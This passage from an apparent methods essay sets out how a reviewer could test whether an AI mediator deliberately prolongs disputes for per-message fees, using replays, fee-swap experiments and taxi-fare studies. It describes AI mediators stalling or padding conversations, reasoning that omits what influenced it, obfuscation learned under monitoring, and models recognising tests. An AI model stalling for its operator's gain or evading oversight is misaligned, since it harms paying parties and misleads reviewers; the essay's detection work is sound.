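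Like the coders, the experts should therefore see the record only up to the first suspicious move, with the private sessions included and the fee terms removed. In the jersey dispute, the record would stop at turn 18, just before the question about postage. Each expert then estimates how many more turns the parties would need with a competent mediator, giving a low, a middle and a high figure. The batch of disputes should include some with no suspicious moves, so that the experts don't go looking for misconduct.

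The experts' accuracy also needs checking, which the reviewer can do by asking them to predict the length of finished disputes whose mediators had no reason to delay. If the experts expect the actual length to fall within their ranges eight times out of ten and it does so only five times, the ranges are too narrow. Their estimates can also have the same flaw as the historical baselines. A mediator who has charged by the hour for 20 years may have learned from her own cases that 40 turns is normal.

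### A range for the jersey dispute

Since every estimate has faults, a reviewer should look for upper and lower limits before choosing a figure in between.

| Assumption | Turns needed | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| The mediator knows everything from the start | 2 | 38 |
| It proposes $70 after turn 16, and each party replies once | 18 | 22 |
| The same, with six turns for the postage | 24 | 16 |
| The parties need all their turns on the refund, but none on postage or the reopened reviews | 28 | 12 |
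| Only the six turns on the reopened reviews were unnecessary | 34 | 6 |
| The dispute is typical of the ten similar ones | 34 | 6 |
| The parties needed every turn to reach a lasting deal | 40 | 0 |

A reasonable estimate is that the dispute needed 24 to 34 turns, which gives an excess of 6 to 16. An estimate of 18 turns is too strict because it leaves no time for the postage. The excess of 16 assumes that the return to the reviews was unnecessary, which is likely but not certain.

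Subtracting the six turns spent on the reviews also assumes that the rest of the dispute would have gone the same way without them. The parties may have softened on the refund while arguing about the reviews. If so, they would have argued longer about the refund without those six turns, and the true excess would be smaller than six. The transcript isn't enough to tell, because it records only the dispute that included the reviews.

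## Replaying the dispute with another mediator

A replay can estimate how long the same parties would have taken from a chosen turn onward with a different mediator, which the transcript doesn't show. The reviewer cuts the transcript at that turn and has AI models play the parties from there, in some runs with the original mediator and in others with a different one, called the comparator. If the parties in the jersey dispute did need to argue about the reviews to become more flexible about the refund, replays without that argument should spend longer on the refund.

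Nobody appears to have used replays to look for delay by a mediator, so the procedure below borrows from research on other AI systems.

### Running the replays

The cut, or branching turn, has to come before the conduct under suspicion. In the jersey dispute, the mediator's suspicious messages begin after turn 18, but by turn 10 it had information showing that the two limits overlapped, which it never used. Turn 10 is therefore a reasonable place to cut. Cutting at turn 18 would treat the eight turns in between as unavoidable, while cutting at turn 1 would leave almost nothing of the real dispute in the replay.

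Next, the reviewer rebuilds what each party privately wanted at that point. Yun and colleagues give every simulated party a private profile containing its objective, its fallback if talks fail, its position on each topic, a persona and 100 points divided among the topics. Before each message, the model playing the party also writes a short thought hidden from the other party and the mediator. The jersey buyer's profile at turn 10 would include her $60 limit and her demand for an apology. It should contain nothing from later in the transcript, because a simulated buyer who already expects to drop the apology will settle too soon. Some facts won't be in the record, such as how much the hostile review upset her, so the reviewer should try several plausible values and use the same ones with both mediators.

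Yun and colleagues' mediators never see the private profiles. In the jersey dispute, however, the original mediator had learned both parties' limits in private sessions, so the comparator mediator needs those limits but nothing else from the profiles.

Each mediator then needs many runs, because a language model's responses vary from run to run. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of AI agents playing a social-deduction game, replays 30 saved games with one player's wording altered. Its model can answer the same prompt differently even on the most predictable setting, so the study also runs control replays with nothing altered. For a mediation, the runs with the original mediator are the control. Without them, the reviewer would be comparing simulated disputes with a real one, and any difference might come from the simulation rather than the change of mediator.

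The control requires the operator's help because the reviewer needs the same version of the model with the same instructions and inputs. If the operator refuses, the reviewer has only one continuation by the original mediator, the one that actually happened.

In every run, the reviewer counts party turns until both parties have accepted terms on every issue. Some runs won't reach that point. Yun and colleagues record an impasse if a party walks away or if the dispute reaches 100 turns. This is fine for measuring agreement, but a measure of time should separate the two, because a walk-away ends the dispute while a dispute still open at turn 100 is censored.

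A mediator that drives off difficult parties can look fast if the average leaves out runs that end in walk-aways. Suppose 10 of the comparator's 50 runs end in walk-aways and the other 40 settle after 16 turns on average. If those 10 would have needed 40 turns each to settle, the average for all 50 would be about 21. The reviewer should therefore report the share of runs that settled by each turn, as well as the average.

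### Replacing the mediator, deleting a message or removing the mediator

| Change | What it isolates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the mediator from the branching turn on | The effect of this mediator compared with another | Which of its messages caused the delay |
| Delete one message and let the same mediator continue | The effect of that message | Delay that the mediator would have caused some other way |
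| Remove the mediator | Whether mediation helped at all | Delay by a mediator that is still better than none |

Replacing the mediator matches the causal claim most closely, because that claim compares this mediator with a competent one. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of AI agents, similarly replaces all of one agent's actions with baseline actions, lets the other agents respond and averages the results over repeated runs.

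Once a replay with another mediator has shown a delay, deleting single events is a better way to find the cause. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) surveys methods that delete, replace or neutralise one event, rerun everything after it and compare the two results. A reviewer could delete the mediator's question about the reviews after turn 26 and see how much sooner the parties settle.

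The parties have to write new messages after the deletion. Turn Surgery, a technique in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), replaces one of a model's earlier messages with a neutral placeholder but keeps everything the user wrote afterwards. This could not measure delay, because the number of party turns would never change. The buyer's message at turn 27 would also answer a question that nobody had asked.

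Deleting one of the mediator's questions can understate how much the mediator prolonged the dispute, even when the replay uses new messages from the parties. A mediator that prolongs disputes might have asked about delivery dates instead of the reviews, and the dispute would have taken just as long.

Comparing a mediated dispute with an unmediated replay sets a low standard for the mediator. A mediator might take 40 turns to settle a dispute that the parties alone would have abandoned, and still have wasted 15 of those turns. Yun and colleagues pair every mediated run with an unmediated one to measure how much the mediator contributed. A reviewer looking for delay assumes that the parties wanted a mediator and asks whether a different one would have been quicker.

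*CC-Mediation*, the benchmark of cross-cultural conflicts, tests a single message rather than a whole mediator. It cuts a dialogue where the conflict breaks out, discards what follows, inserts a mediator's message and lets the speakers continue. For its training data, it compares a message written with guidance on strategy to one written without, and keeps the guided message only if it did better on both of the benchmark's measures. That is a sensible way to collect good examples, but a reviewer has to count every replay, because keeping only those in which the comparator did better would guarantee the result.

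### Fifty replays of the jersey dispute

Suppose the reviewer runs 50 replays from turn 10 with each mediator, and all 100 end in agreement. The parties need an average of 28 further turns with the original mediator and 16 with the comparator. The standard deviation, which measures how much the runs vary, is 10 turns in each group.

The difference is 12 turns, and its standard error is

√(10²/50 + 10²/50) = 2

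The 95% confidence interval is 12 ± 1.96 × 2, or about 8 to 16 turns. Ten replays with each mediator would have given an interval of roughly 3 to 21, which is too wide to be much use.

Adding the comparator's 16 turns to the first 10 gives 26, which is within the 24 to 34 turns that the dispute needed according to the other methods. The original mediator's average of 28 is close to the 30 turns that the real parties took after turn 10, which is mildly reassuring about the simulation.

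If the operator had refused to let the reviewer run its mediator, the evidence would be much weaker. The real continuation took 30 turns, which is 1.4 standard deviations above the comparator's average. If replay lengths follow a bell curve, about one in 12 of the comparator's replays would take at least that long.

Replays can also show whether a suspicious move was a one-off. If the original mediator reopens a settled point in 35 of its 50 runs and the comparator does so in two, the return to the reviews was probably a habit. If each does so in two runs, it was more likely an accident, and the 12 turns must have another cause.

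These results would support the claim that the mediator caused the delay. Both sets of replays start from the same messages with the same simulated parties, so apart from chance, only the choice of mediator can explain the difference. Whether the same would be true of real disputes depends on how realistic the simulated parties are. The confidence interval doesn't account for this, since running 5,000 replays with an unrealistic buyer would narrow the interval without correcting the error that the buyer introduces.

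The replays don't show whether the mediator prolonged the dispute deliberately, because a clumsy mediator with no stake in its length could produce the same figures.

### Slow mediators with nothing to gain

Benchmarks contain many mediators of that kind. Yun and colleagues ran eight models with the same instructions and no payment. Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B started speaking earliest and spoke most often, on 32.3% and 31.1% of party turns, but closed the least of the gap to full agreement, 19.9% and 15.7%. GPT-5.4-mini spoke on 22.6% of turns and closed 34.4% of the gap.

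In transactional disputes, the category closest to a quarrel over a jersey, Qwen3-30B scored −7.9%, meaning the parties ended up further apart than they would have been on their own. A reviewer who saw one of those transcripts might suspect sabotage. Speaking rarely does not guarantee skill. Nemotron-3-120B spoke least, on 14.6% of turns, and closed only 20.4% of the gap.

Poor timing can also be unintentional. The models tested in *CC-Mediation* were poor at choosing when to step in. Some did worse than guessing, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered their accuracy further. Training on the benchmark's own examples raised the accuracy of three models above 91%, which suggests that the earlier errors came from a lack of skill.

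Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, tested seven models on complaints from simulated customers. GPT-5 took 10.3 turns per conversation and DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 6.7, although they handled the complaints about equally well. Llama 3.3 70B took 10.1 turns and handled them much worse than either. Unlike a mediator, a customer service agent represents the company, but the result shows that one model's conversations can be over 50% longer than another's without a financial incentive to prolong them. A replay difference of 12 turns could reflect the same sort of variation.

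### How closely simulated parties resemble people

The evidence on simulated disputants is mixed, and most of it doesn't concern time. Yun and colleagues generated pairs of conversations that differed in how emotionally reactive one party was supposed to be, and asked people to choose the more reactive one. For the best of seven models, the choice matched the setting in 87.2% of 160 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They report this as persona fidelity, but it shows only that the model could make a party more or less reactive on request. They didn't test whether that party made concessions at the same pace as a real one.

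The selection of cases has a similar limit, because real people might have settled some of the disputes that the simulated parties couldn't. With only three unmediated runs, the selection also depends heavily on chance. A simulated dispute that settles unaided 30% of the time has a 34% chance of not settling in any of the three runs.

The best evidence on length comes from *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared 248 human disputes from KODIS, the collection behind the jersey example, with 250 simulated disputes from each of four language models. They matched the models' personalities and priorities to the distribution among the human participants. The disputes had no mediator.

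| Disputants | Average rounds | Disputes ending in a walk-away |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5.48 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.56 | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.34 | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.26 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.63 | 53% |

All four models took longer than the humans, and Gemini took more than twice as long. Claude's mix of bargaining strategies was the closest to the humans', but Claude never walked away, so a model can be realistic in one respect and badly wrong in another. Kwon and colleagues also found that models sometimes bargained in ways that didn't fit their assigned priorities. In a replay, a model playing the buyer might accept $50 even though her minimum is $60. The reviewer should check how often this happens with each mediator.

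These models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a more detailed personality is unlikely to fix the problem on its own. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found that agreeable agents got worse deals with all three models they tested, while no personality trait predicted how well the human disputants did. More neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, but none of the models showed this pattern.

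Several studies find that simulated people are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated customers are more polite, less accusatory and more forthcoming with information than real ones, which creates an "easy mode" for the AI agents they test. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites other work with similar findings.

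*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also gives some reason to worry that simulated parties are too reasonable. The study used 330 real Chinese civil disputes to generate more than 14,000 mediations. Legal experts compared simulated with human mediation in 20 disputes and saw no difference on most points. But they thought the simulated parties communicated more effectively in 50% of the disputes, and the human parties in only 5%.

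*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that simulated users can be an effective and cheap substitute for people when testing AI assistants. However, someone asking an assistant for help has little reason to hide a limit or hold out for an apology. Another study, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), abandoned simulating whole conversations because the results differed from human ones. It changed one human message at a time and examined only the assistant's next reply. This method is more reliable, but it can't show how long a dispute would have lasted.

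### How unrealistic parties distort the result

Simulated parties that don't stop naturally can inflate the difference between mediators or leave it unchanged. If they exchange four turns of thanks after every agreement, both averages rise by four and the difference is still 12. Stopping the count at the final acceptance removes those turns. But if the parties take twice as many turns throughout, a true difference of 6 turns (14 with the original mediator and 8 with the comparator) will appear as 12. A turn limit can make the difference look smaller than it is. If many of the original mediator's replays reach a limit of 100 turns and the reviewer counts them as 100, that mediator's average will be too low.

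Simulated parties that concede too easily are harder to correct for because they don't affect both mediators equally. Suppose the comparator immediately proposes $70. A compliant buyer accepts in her next message, while a real buyer who had been asking for $100 might have argued for ten more turns. The original mediator never makes a proposal, so her compliance doesn't help it, and the replays exaggerate the difference between the two mediators.

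Compliance in simulated parties can also hide a delay. When the original mediator asks whether everyone is still comfortable with the arrangement for the reviews, a compliant simulated buyer says yes, so the replay leaves out the six-turn argument that followed in the real dispute.

The choice of simulator can change the results. When Ng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the customer, conversations became shorter with all seven agents, by 8% to 20%. The gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as agents shrank from 4.2 turns to 3.4, and Llama 3.3 70B replaced GPT-5 as the slowest agent. When Yun and colleagues changed the model that played the parties, the mediators' scores shifted, but their relative strengths and weaknesses stayed much the same.

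A reviewer should repeat the replays with at least one other model playing the parties. If the difference between mediators is 12 turns with one model and 10 with another, the exact figure is uncertain, but it's fairly safe to conclude which mediator took longer. If it is 12 with one and 1 with the other, the replays haven't shown that the mediator caused the extra turns.

### Calibrating on real disputes

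The best way to check the simulator is to replay disputes whose real length is known. The reviewer keeps some finished disputes out of the data used to adjust the simulator, preferably ones whose mediators had no reason to delay. The reviewer then cuts each transcript at a similar stage, rebuilds the parties' private states and replays the rest with the same mediator. The simulated disputes should match the real ones in average length, variation in length and how often somebody walks away.

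Suppose 40 such disputes actually took another 15 turns on average, but their replays took 20. The simulator then lengthens disputes by a third, so dividing by 4/3 reduces the jersey difference from 12 turns to 9 and its interval to about 6 to 12. The interval should be wider than this, because 40 disputes give only a rough estimate of how much the simulator lengthens them.

This correction assumes that the simulator stretches disputes equally for both mediators, which may be false if the parties are too compliant. The reviewer can test this by calibrating separately on disputes in which the mediator proposed terms early and those in which it didn't. A better test would use an experiment like Hale and Gratch's, in which similar people had an AI mediator, a human one or none. If the simulator reproduced the real differences in length between those groups, the reviewer could place some trust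 in it.

Ratings of realism are not a substitute for checking the length of simulated conversations. In Ng and colleagues' study, people with experience of service work rated the plausibility of the ending 4 or 5 out of 5 for 94.8% of the simulated conversations. The conversations could still be a third too long on average, even if each ending is plausible.

Suitable transcripts will be hard to find. If the reviewer has to use a public collection, the model playing the parties may have been trained on it and partly memorized how the disputes ended.

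### Choosing a fair comparator

The causal claim refers to a competent mediator, not the best one available. Most honest mediators would seem to cause delay when compared with a brilliant one. It is safer to compare the original with several competent mediators. The original's 28 further turns would be exceptional if eight such mediators' averages range from 14 to 19, but only slightly more than the slowest mediator's if the averages range from 14 to 27. The eight models in Yun and colleagues' benchmark could serve as a starting pool, because they have all mediated the same disputes under the same instructions.

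Reviewers must judge a mediator's competence for the type of dispute in question. Qwen3-30B, which did harm in transactional disputes, closed 48.6% of the gap in healthcare disputes, the best result of the eight. Reviewers should also choose the comparators before running any replays, or they will be tempted to keep the one that makes the original look worst.

A comparator may also be fast for bad reasons. Of the agents Ng and colleagues tested, Qwen3-32B was one of the quickest, at 6.8 turns. But in 92% of the conversations they examined, it offered compensation in its first turn, when the customer had revealed less than a fifth of the relevant facts. A similarly hasty mediator might settle the jersey dispute quickly by pressing the seller for a full refund or by leaving out the postage. The comparator's agreements should cover the same issues as the original agreement, fall within both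 parties' limits, and leave neither party much worse off than the original did.

The comparator needs the same powers as the original. Chen and colleagues gave some of their simulated mediators a legal search tool and withheld it from others. If only the comparator had such a tool, it might finish sooner because it could look up the law on refunds, so the difference in length would be little evidence of how the original used the time. The comparator also should not come from a service that rewards long conversations, since it may have the same tendency to prolong disputes as the mediator under review.

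Ideally, the comparator and the simulated parties should also be different models, in case a model responds unusually well to messages in its own style. Ng and colleagues found a related bias in scoring, in which each of four models gave its largest advantage to agents from its own family.

The last choice is which instructions to give the comparator. The replay compares two models doing the same job if the comparator gets the operator's own instructions, and compares the whole service with an ordinary alternative if it gets neutral ones. Running both can help locate the cause of a delay. If the comparator takes 16 further turns with neutral instructions and 27 with the operator's, most of the delay comes from the operator's instructions.

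## Testing whether the delay follows the mediator's incentives

In the replays of the jersey dispute, the parties needed 12 more turns with the suspected mediator than with the comparator. A clumsy mediator with nothing to gain could have caused the same delay. To test whether the delay has a purpose, the reviewer can run the replays again with the same mediator and change only whether its operator earns money from every message. If the mediator is slower when the operator does, at least part of the delay depends on that incentive.

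Nobody appears to have published an incentive test for an AI mediator, so the design below borrows from economists' work on taxi drivers.

### Changing only the fee

A language model doesn't receive the fee, so the fee can affect it only through its training or its input. The reviewer should start with the mediator's real instructions. If they mention the charge per message, the reviewer can replace that sentence with a flat fee in half of the runs. For example, "The operator earns $1 for each message you send" could become "The operator earns $30 for this dispute, however many messages you send." The two fees are equal if the mediator sends 30 messages, so neither version describes an obviously more valuable case.

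If nothing in the mediator's input mentioned the fee, the mediator can't have been responding to it during the real dispute. Adding a sentence about the fee would then show only what the model might do with that information. Some operators may have separate instructions for customers who pay by the message and customers on a flat fee. Swapping the instructions would test whether the operator's own choices vary with the fee.

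The model version, the branching turn and the parties' private limits stay the same. The simulated parties shouldn't see the fee sentence, because parties who pay by the message have a reason to hurry, which could hide the mediator's delay.

The comparator also has to run under both fees, because a sentence about charging for messages might affect any model, for instance by making it write shorter messages and therefore more of them. Comparing the comparator's runs under the two fees gives an estimate of that effect.

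### Dividing up the 12 turns

Suppose the reviewer runs 50 replays in each of four groups and gets these averages for the turns needed after turn 10:

| | Paid per message | Flat fee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected mediator | 28 | 20 | 8 |
| Comparator | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| Gap between them | 12 | 5 | 7 |

The suspected mediator takes eight turns longer when messages earn money. The comparator takes one turn longer, which the reviewer treats as the effect of the wording. That leaves

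(28 − 20) − (16 − 15) = 7

turns that follow the pay. The other five turns of the gap persist on a flat fee, when delay earns nothing, so poor skill or habit has to explain them. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences.

The result is less certain than the 12-turn gap because it depends on four averages instead of two. With 50 replays in each group and a standard deviation of 10 turns, the standard error is √(4 × 10²/50), or about 2.8, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 12.5 turns. The mediator probably responds to pay, but the size of the response is uncertain. With 200 replays in each group, the interval would be roughly 4 to 10 turns.

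The calculation also assumes that the comparator doesn't prolong disputes for money. If it had taken 21 turns when paid per message, the same calculation would give (28 − 20) − (21 − 15) = 2, and the suspected mediator would look almost innocent because the comparator had the same fault. It helps to test a third version of the sentence, "Each message costs the operator $1." A mediator that prolongs disputes for money should take fewer turns with this version than on a flat fee, while one that merely reacts to any mention of charges should again take more.

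The reviewer should also check whether the mediator reopens settled points less often on a flat fee. In the earlier replays, it did so in 35 of 50 runs. If that falls to 12 of 50 on a flat fee, the return to the reviews was probably connected with pay. If it stays at 35, the mediator reopens points regardless of the fee, and the seven turns come from something else.

### When the fee makes no difference

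If the suspected mediator had taken 28 further turns under both fees, the delay would have been just as long, but nothing would connect it to the stated fee.

The test may have been too small to detect a real effect. With 50 replays in each group, a true effect of three turns would produce a statistically significant result less than one time in five. A reviewer who finds no effect should therefore report the largest effect consistent with the data.

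A trained habit of prolonging disputes is harder to rule out because it doesn't vary with the stated fee. The incentive test can't distinguish a mediator with this habit from an unskilled one, but researchers can estimate how often it misses the habit by testing mediators they have trained to prolong disputes.

Comparing versions of the model can narrow down the cause of the delay. Many operators start with a general-purpose model and train it further. If the general model takes 16 turns with the operator's instructions and the retrained one takes 28, the extra training added the delay. The reviewer then needs the training records, because the operator may have rewarded something harmless, such as high ratings from the parties, and lengthened disputes by accident.

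The reviewer may also have varied the wrong incentive. A mediator that favours an insurer with many cases has a reason to delay the insurer's payments, whatever fee the mediator charges. To test for that, the reviewer would change which party is the regular customer.

### Taxi drivers and the shortest route

A taxi passenger in an unfamiliar city can't easily tell whether the driver took a sensible route. Economists call such services credence goods: the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer may not find out even afterwards. Mediation has the same problem, but taxis are much easier to study, since a researcher with a map can work out the shortest route.

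Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, sent undercover passengers across Athens in groups of three. They took separate taxis from the same place to the same destination, a minute or two apart, carrying hidden GPS loggers. One passenger named the destination in Greek. Another added that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same in English. Over 348 rides, drivers took the two who seemed unfamiliar with Athens on detours about twice as long as the first passenger's (Balafoutas 2013, *Don't get taken for a ride*).

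The detours were fairly small. In an earlier version of the study, based on 174 rides, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) found that the average route was 5% longer than the shortest possible one for passengers who seemed local and 10% longer for the others. The longer routes didn't save time. Incompetence poorly explains the detours, because drivers took better routes when the passenger seemed likely to notice.

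This experiment varied the drivers' chance of getting away with a detour without changing their pay. A reviewer could copy it by having the simulated parties mention, in half of the replays, that they have used the service many times. The result would be harder to interpret, though, because newcomers to mediation may need more explanation, whereas the direct route to a hotel is the same length for every passenger.

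*Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market* (Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2013) reports a second experiment in Athens, in which half of the passengers on 256 rides mentioned that an employer would reimburse them. These passengers' detours were no longer than the others' (*p* = 0.70), but drivers overcharged 35.2% of them, compared with 22.7% of the rest, mostly by adding bogus surcharges. The pattern was the same in the final study of 400 rides, where drivers overcharged 37% of the passengers who mentioned reimbursement and 20% of the others, according to an article by Balafoutas for LSE Business Review.

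The researchers suggest that overcharging was more attractive because it uses no extra fuel, and because a passenger who doesn't mind the bill may still object to arriving late. Similarly, a mediator paid by the message can split one message into three, which triples the charge without adding any party turns. Measuring excess duration would not detect this, so the reviewer should also count the mediator's messages under each fee.

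### Metered and flat fares in New York

The study most like the incentive test is *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, 2019). New York taxis charge by distance on most routes but a flat $52 between Manhattan and JFK airport. Uber drivers serve as the comparator because Uber charges by distance and time on every route and makes detours riskier for drivers. Uber passengers can follow the route on their phones, rate the driver and complain easily.

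The researchers describe the distance of a trip as

*d* = *d*₀ × (*a* + *x* + *ε*)

where *d*₀ is the length of the best route, *a* is the driver's ability (1 is perfect and higher is worse), *x* is deliberate detour and *ε* is luck. When a taxi and an Uber make the same trip, the difference between their distances combines a gap in ability with a gap in detours. A flat fare removes the taxi driver's reason to detour but leaves the driver's ability unchanged, so comparing metered with flat-fare trips can separate the two. In the jersey dispute, the five turns that remain on a flat fee correspond to the gap in ability and the seven that follow the pay correspond to the detour.

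The study used 90,431 pairs of trips between the same places that started within 15 minutes of each other. On metered airport routes, taxis drove about 8% further relative to Uber than they did on short trips within Manhattan, where a detour earns little. There was no such difference on the flat-fare JFK route. JFK trips are also the longest, so if taxi drivers were worse at finding their way, the extra distance should have shown up there.

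Nobody assigned these fares at random, and nearly all the metered airport trips were to or from LaGuardia, so some peculiarity of that route could have produced the result. When the researchers checked trips between LaGuardia and Midtown, they found that taxi drivers often chose the bridge that made the trip longest, which usually took more time as well. Drivers with more experience of the route did this more, whereas they should have done it less if the cause were ignorance. Uber supplied the data and employed one of the three researchers, so the result calls for some caution. An incentive test on a mediator avoids the problem of different routes, because the replayed disputes are identical up to the branching turn.

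*Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (Tang, 2020) found that New York drivers who detour almost always do so and the rest almost never do, which suggests a fixed trait. However, VoxEU's *How digital platforms reduce moral hazard* reports that 1,892 taxi drivers who moved to Uber stopped detouring after the move. Uber also pays for distance, so the closer monitoring probably explains the change better than the pay does. Behaviour that looks fixed under one arrangement can disappear under another, so a reviewer shouldn't label a delay as habit after varying only the fee.

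### Where the comparison with taxis fails

The drivers in these studies kept the extra money. Balafoutas and colleagues point out that car mechanics and doctors on fixed wages have weaker reasons to provide unnecessary services. An AI mediator is more like the mechanic on a fixed wage, since someone else collects the fee. Its operator's interest can influence it only through instructions or training, and may not influence it at all.

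A detour also keeps drivers from taking another fare, which helps explain why they drive efficiently in busy parts of Manhattan. But an AI system can handle many disputes at once, so its operator loses almost nothing when one takes longer.

The biggest difference is that a dispute, unlike a ride, has no fixed route to measure delay against. A passenger's conversation doesn't change the length of the road, but every answer in a mediation can move the parties closer together or further apart. A question that looks like a detour might make a later concession possible. The replays account for this only to the extent that the simulated parties respond as real ones would.

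### Lawyers' fees and the risk of haste

Studies of lawyers involve real disputes, but the shortest route to settlement is unknown. In *The Impact of Attorney Compensation on the Timing of Settlements*, Helland and Klick (2006) examined class actions in US federal courts and found that plaintiffs' lawyers who expected an hourly fee delayed settlement to earn more, while those who expected a percentage of the settlement finished sooner. The two fee arrangements involved different cases and different lawyers, and courts might use hourly fees in cases that would have been slow anyway.

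A change in the law gives a cleaner comparison, because the lawyers and clients didn't choose it. *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation* uses medical malpractice claims in Florida from around the time a law limited contingency fees, which pay the lawyer only if the client wins. It also concludes that hourly fees delay settlement.

Neither result shows how long the cases needed. A lawyer paid a percentage may settle too early, because more months of work would add little to the fee. The suspected mediator may likewise take only 20 turns on a flat fee because it rushes, and some of the seven-turn difference would then come from rushing rather than delay. To check this, the reviewer can add a group of replays with no sentence about the fee. If the mediator takes about 20 turns in that group, charging by the message slows it down. If it takes about 28, the flat fee speeds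 it up, and the reviewer should check whether the quicker agreements left anything out.

### Padding as a rival explanation

Many chatbots end their answers with a question or an offer to do more. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this interaction padding, which covers wordy answers and follow-up questions that prolong a conversation unnecessarily. It is one of 11 manipulative patterns they identified from earlier research and reports of AI incidents. They say such patterns may be deliberate or emerge by accident in training, and they don't attribute intent to the model. The 34 people they showed examples to often missed wordiness or accepted it as normal chatbot behaviour.

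A mediator built on a general-purpose model could inherit that model's habit of prolonging conversations. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, argue that companies optimise these models for continued engagement and give them only weak ways of ending a conversation. Their evidence comes from 18 people who used chatbots for emotional support, and they didn't measure padding. If they are right, the habit benefits the model's developer, which may have no connection to the mediation service. The service would be deliberately prolonging disputes only if its operator chose or kept the model because it was slow.

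Apart from lack of skill, padding is the most likely explanation for the five turns that remain under a flat fee. It does not easily explain the seven that depend on how the mediator is paid, because a general habit would not be expected to vary with a sentence about fees.

The timing of the extra questions is another clue to whether a mediator is padding or deliberately delaying. A mediator that pads should ask them throughout the dispute, including at turn 3, when nobody is near a deal, whereas one that wants to delay settlement gains most by asking them when a deal is close. In the jersey dispute, both suspicious questions came when only the refund was unresolved. This fits deliberate delay slightly better, but two questions are far too few to establish a pattern.

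The reviewer can also instruct the mediator to ask questions only when the answer could change the terms. If this cuts a flat-fee mediator from 20 turns to 16, most of the delay that remained under the flat fee was padding. An operator who knew about this simple remedy and didn't use it would need to justify that choice.

### Instructions, working notes and explanations

The operator's instructions are the most direct evidence of what the operator wanted. An order to keep both sides talking for as long as possible needs little interpretation, but "Make sure the parties are comfortable with every term" could be good practice or a polite way of telling the mediator to reopen terms. A dated history of the instructions can help distinguish the two. If the operator added that sentence in the week it switched from flat fees to charging by the message, good practice becomes a less convincing explanation.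 A mention of the fee in the instructions can also be innocent, since parties may ask the mediator what the service costs.

A plan to delay in the mediator's working notes is strong evidence of deliberate prolongation, but the absence of such a plan is only weak evidence against it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study from the AI company Anthropic, researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. A sentence about fees could likewise influence a mediator without being mentioned in its notes.

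Training can make the mediator's notes less informative. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that a model penalised for writing about cheating could learn to cheat without writing about it. The reviewer should therefore ask whether the operator or developer ever trained the mediator on the content of its notes.

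Notes that mention the fee also need careful reading. A keyword search would flag "The operator is paid per message, but they are ready to settle, so I'll propose $70" as suspicious, even though it shows that the mediator knew about the incentive and acted against it.

Asking the mediator why it went back to the reviews is of limited use. A model questioned after the dispute usually has only the transcript, so it may invent a reason that fits, as any outside reader could. It may also admit to stalling too readily. Shi and colleagues list habitual agreement with the user among their manipulative patterns, and a reviewer who asks "Were you trying to drag this out?" invites such agreement. One check is to give the comparator the same transcript, tell it that it wrote the mediator's messages, and ask the same question. If both models give the same explanation, the suspected mediator's answer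 shows no inside knowledge.

### Mediators that recognise a test

Unlike the Athens drivers, who didn't know that researchers were watching them, an AI mediator in a replay might detect that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test material from real conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models may well do better. But a model that can spot a test when asked may not check for one unprompted or change its behaviour as a result.

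A mediator that recognises the test could bias the result in either direction. It might behave well, especially if the sentence about earning $1 per message looks like bait, and the reviewer would then underestimate the effect of pay. Or it might take the sentence as a sign that it is supposed to delay, and do so more than it would in real disputes.

The fee sentence should therefore appear where the operator's system normally puts it, in the operator's own words, among the usual details of a case. The reviewer can also compare the mediator's conduct in the replays with its conduct in the real case. In the jersey dispute, it averaged 28 further turns in the replays and took 30 in the real case, so there is no sign that it behaved better in the replays. One dispute is too few to be confident, so the reviewer should repeat the comparison on several finished cases. If the operator has ever changed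 its prices without changing the model, the reviewer can also compare disputes from before and after the change, since nothing in them would have indicated to the mediator that it was being tested.

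## Testing the detector on mediators known to prolong disputes

After coding the jersey dispute, replaying it and varying the fee, a reviewer will have judged whether the mediator prolonged it deliberately. To learn how often such judgments are wrong, researchers have to try the same procedure on disputes where they already know the answer. The procedure is a detector whether people or software carry it out. Nobody appears to have tested one on mediators. The published trials concern other kinds of AI misconduct, so their results apply to mediation only by analogy.

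### Why real transcripts lack reliable labels

The parties to a real dispute seldom know whether the mediator delayed on purpose, and an operator who knows has a reason to deny it. Complaints are weak evidence of deliberate delay, because people complain about long disputes whatever made them long. Experts could label the transcripts, but they would look for reopened points and late issues, the same markers the detector uses, so even perfect agreement with their labels might not show that the detector can identify deliberate delay.

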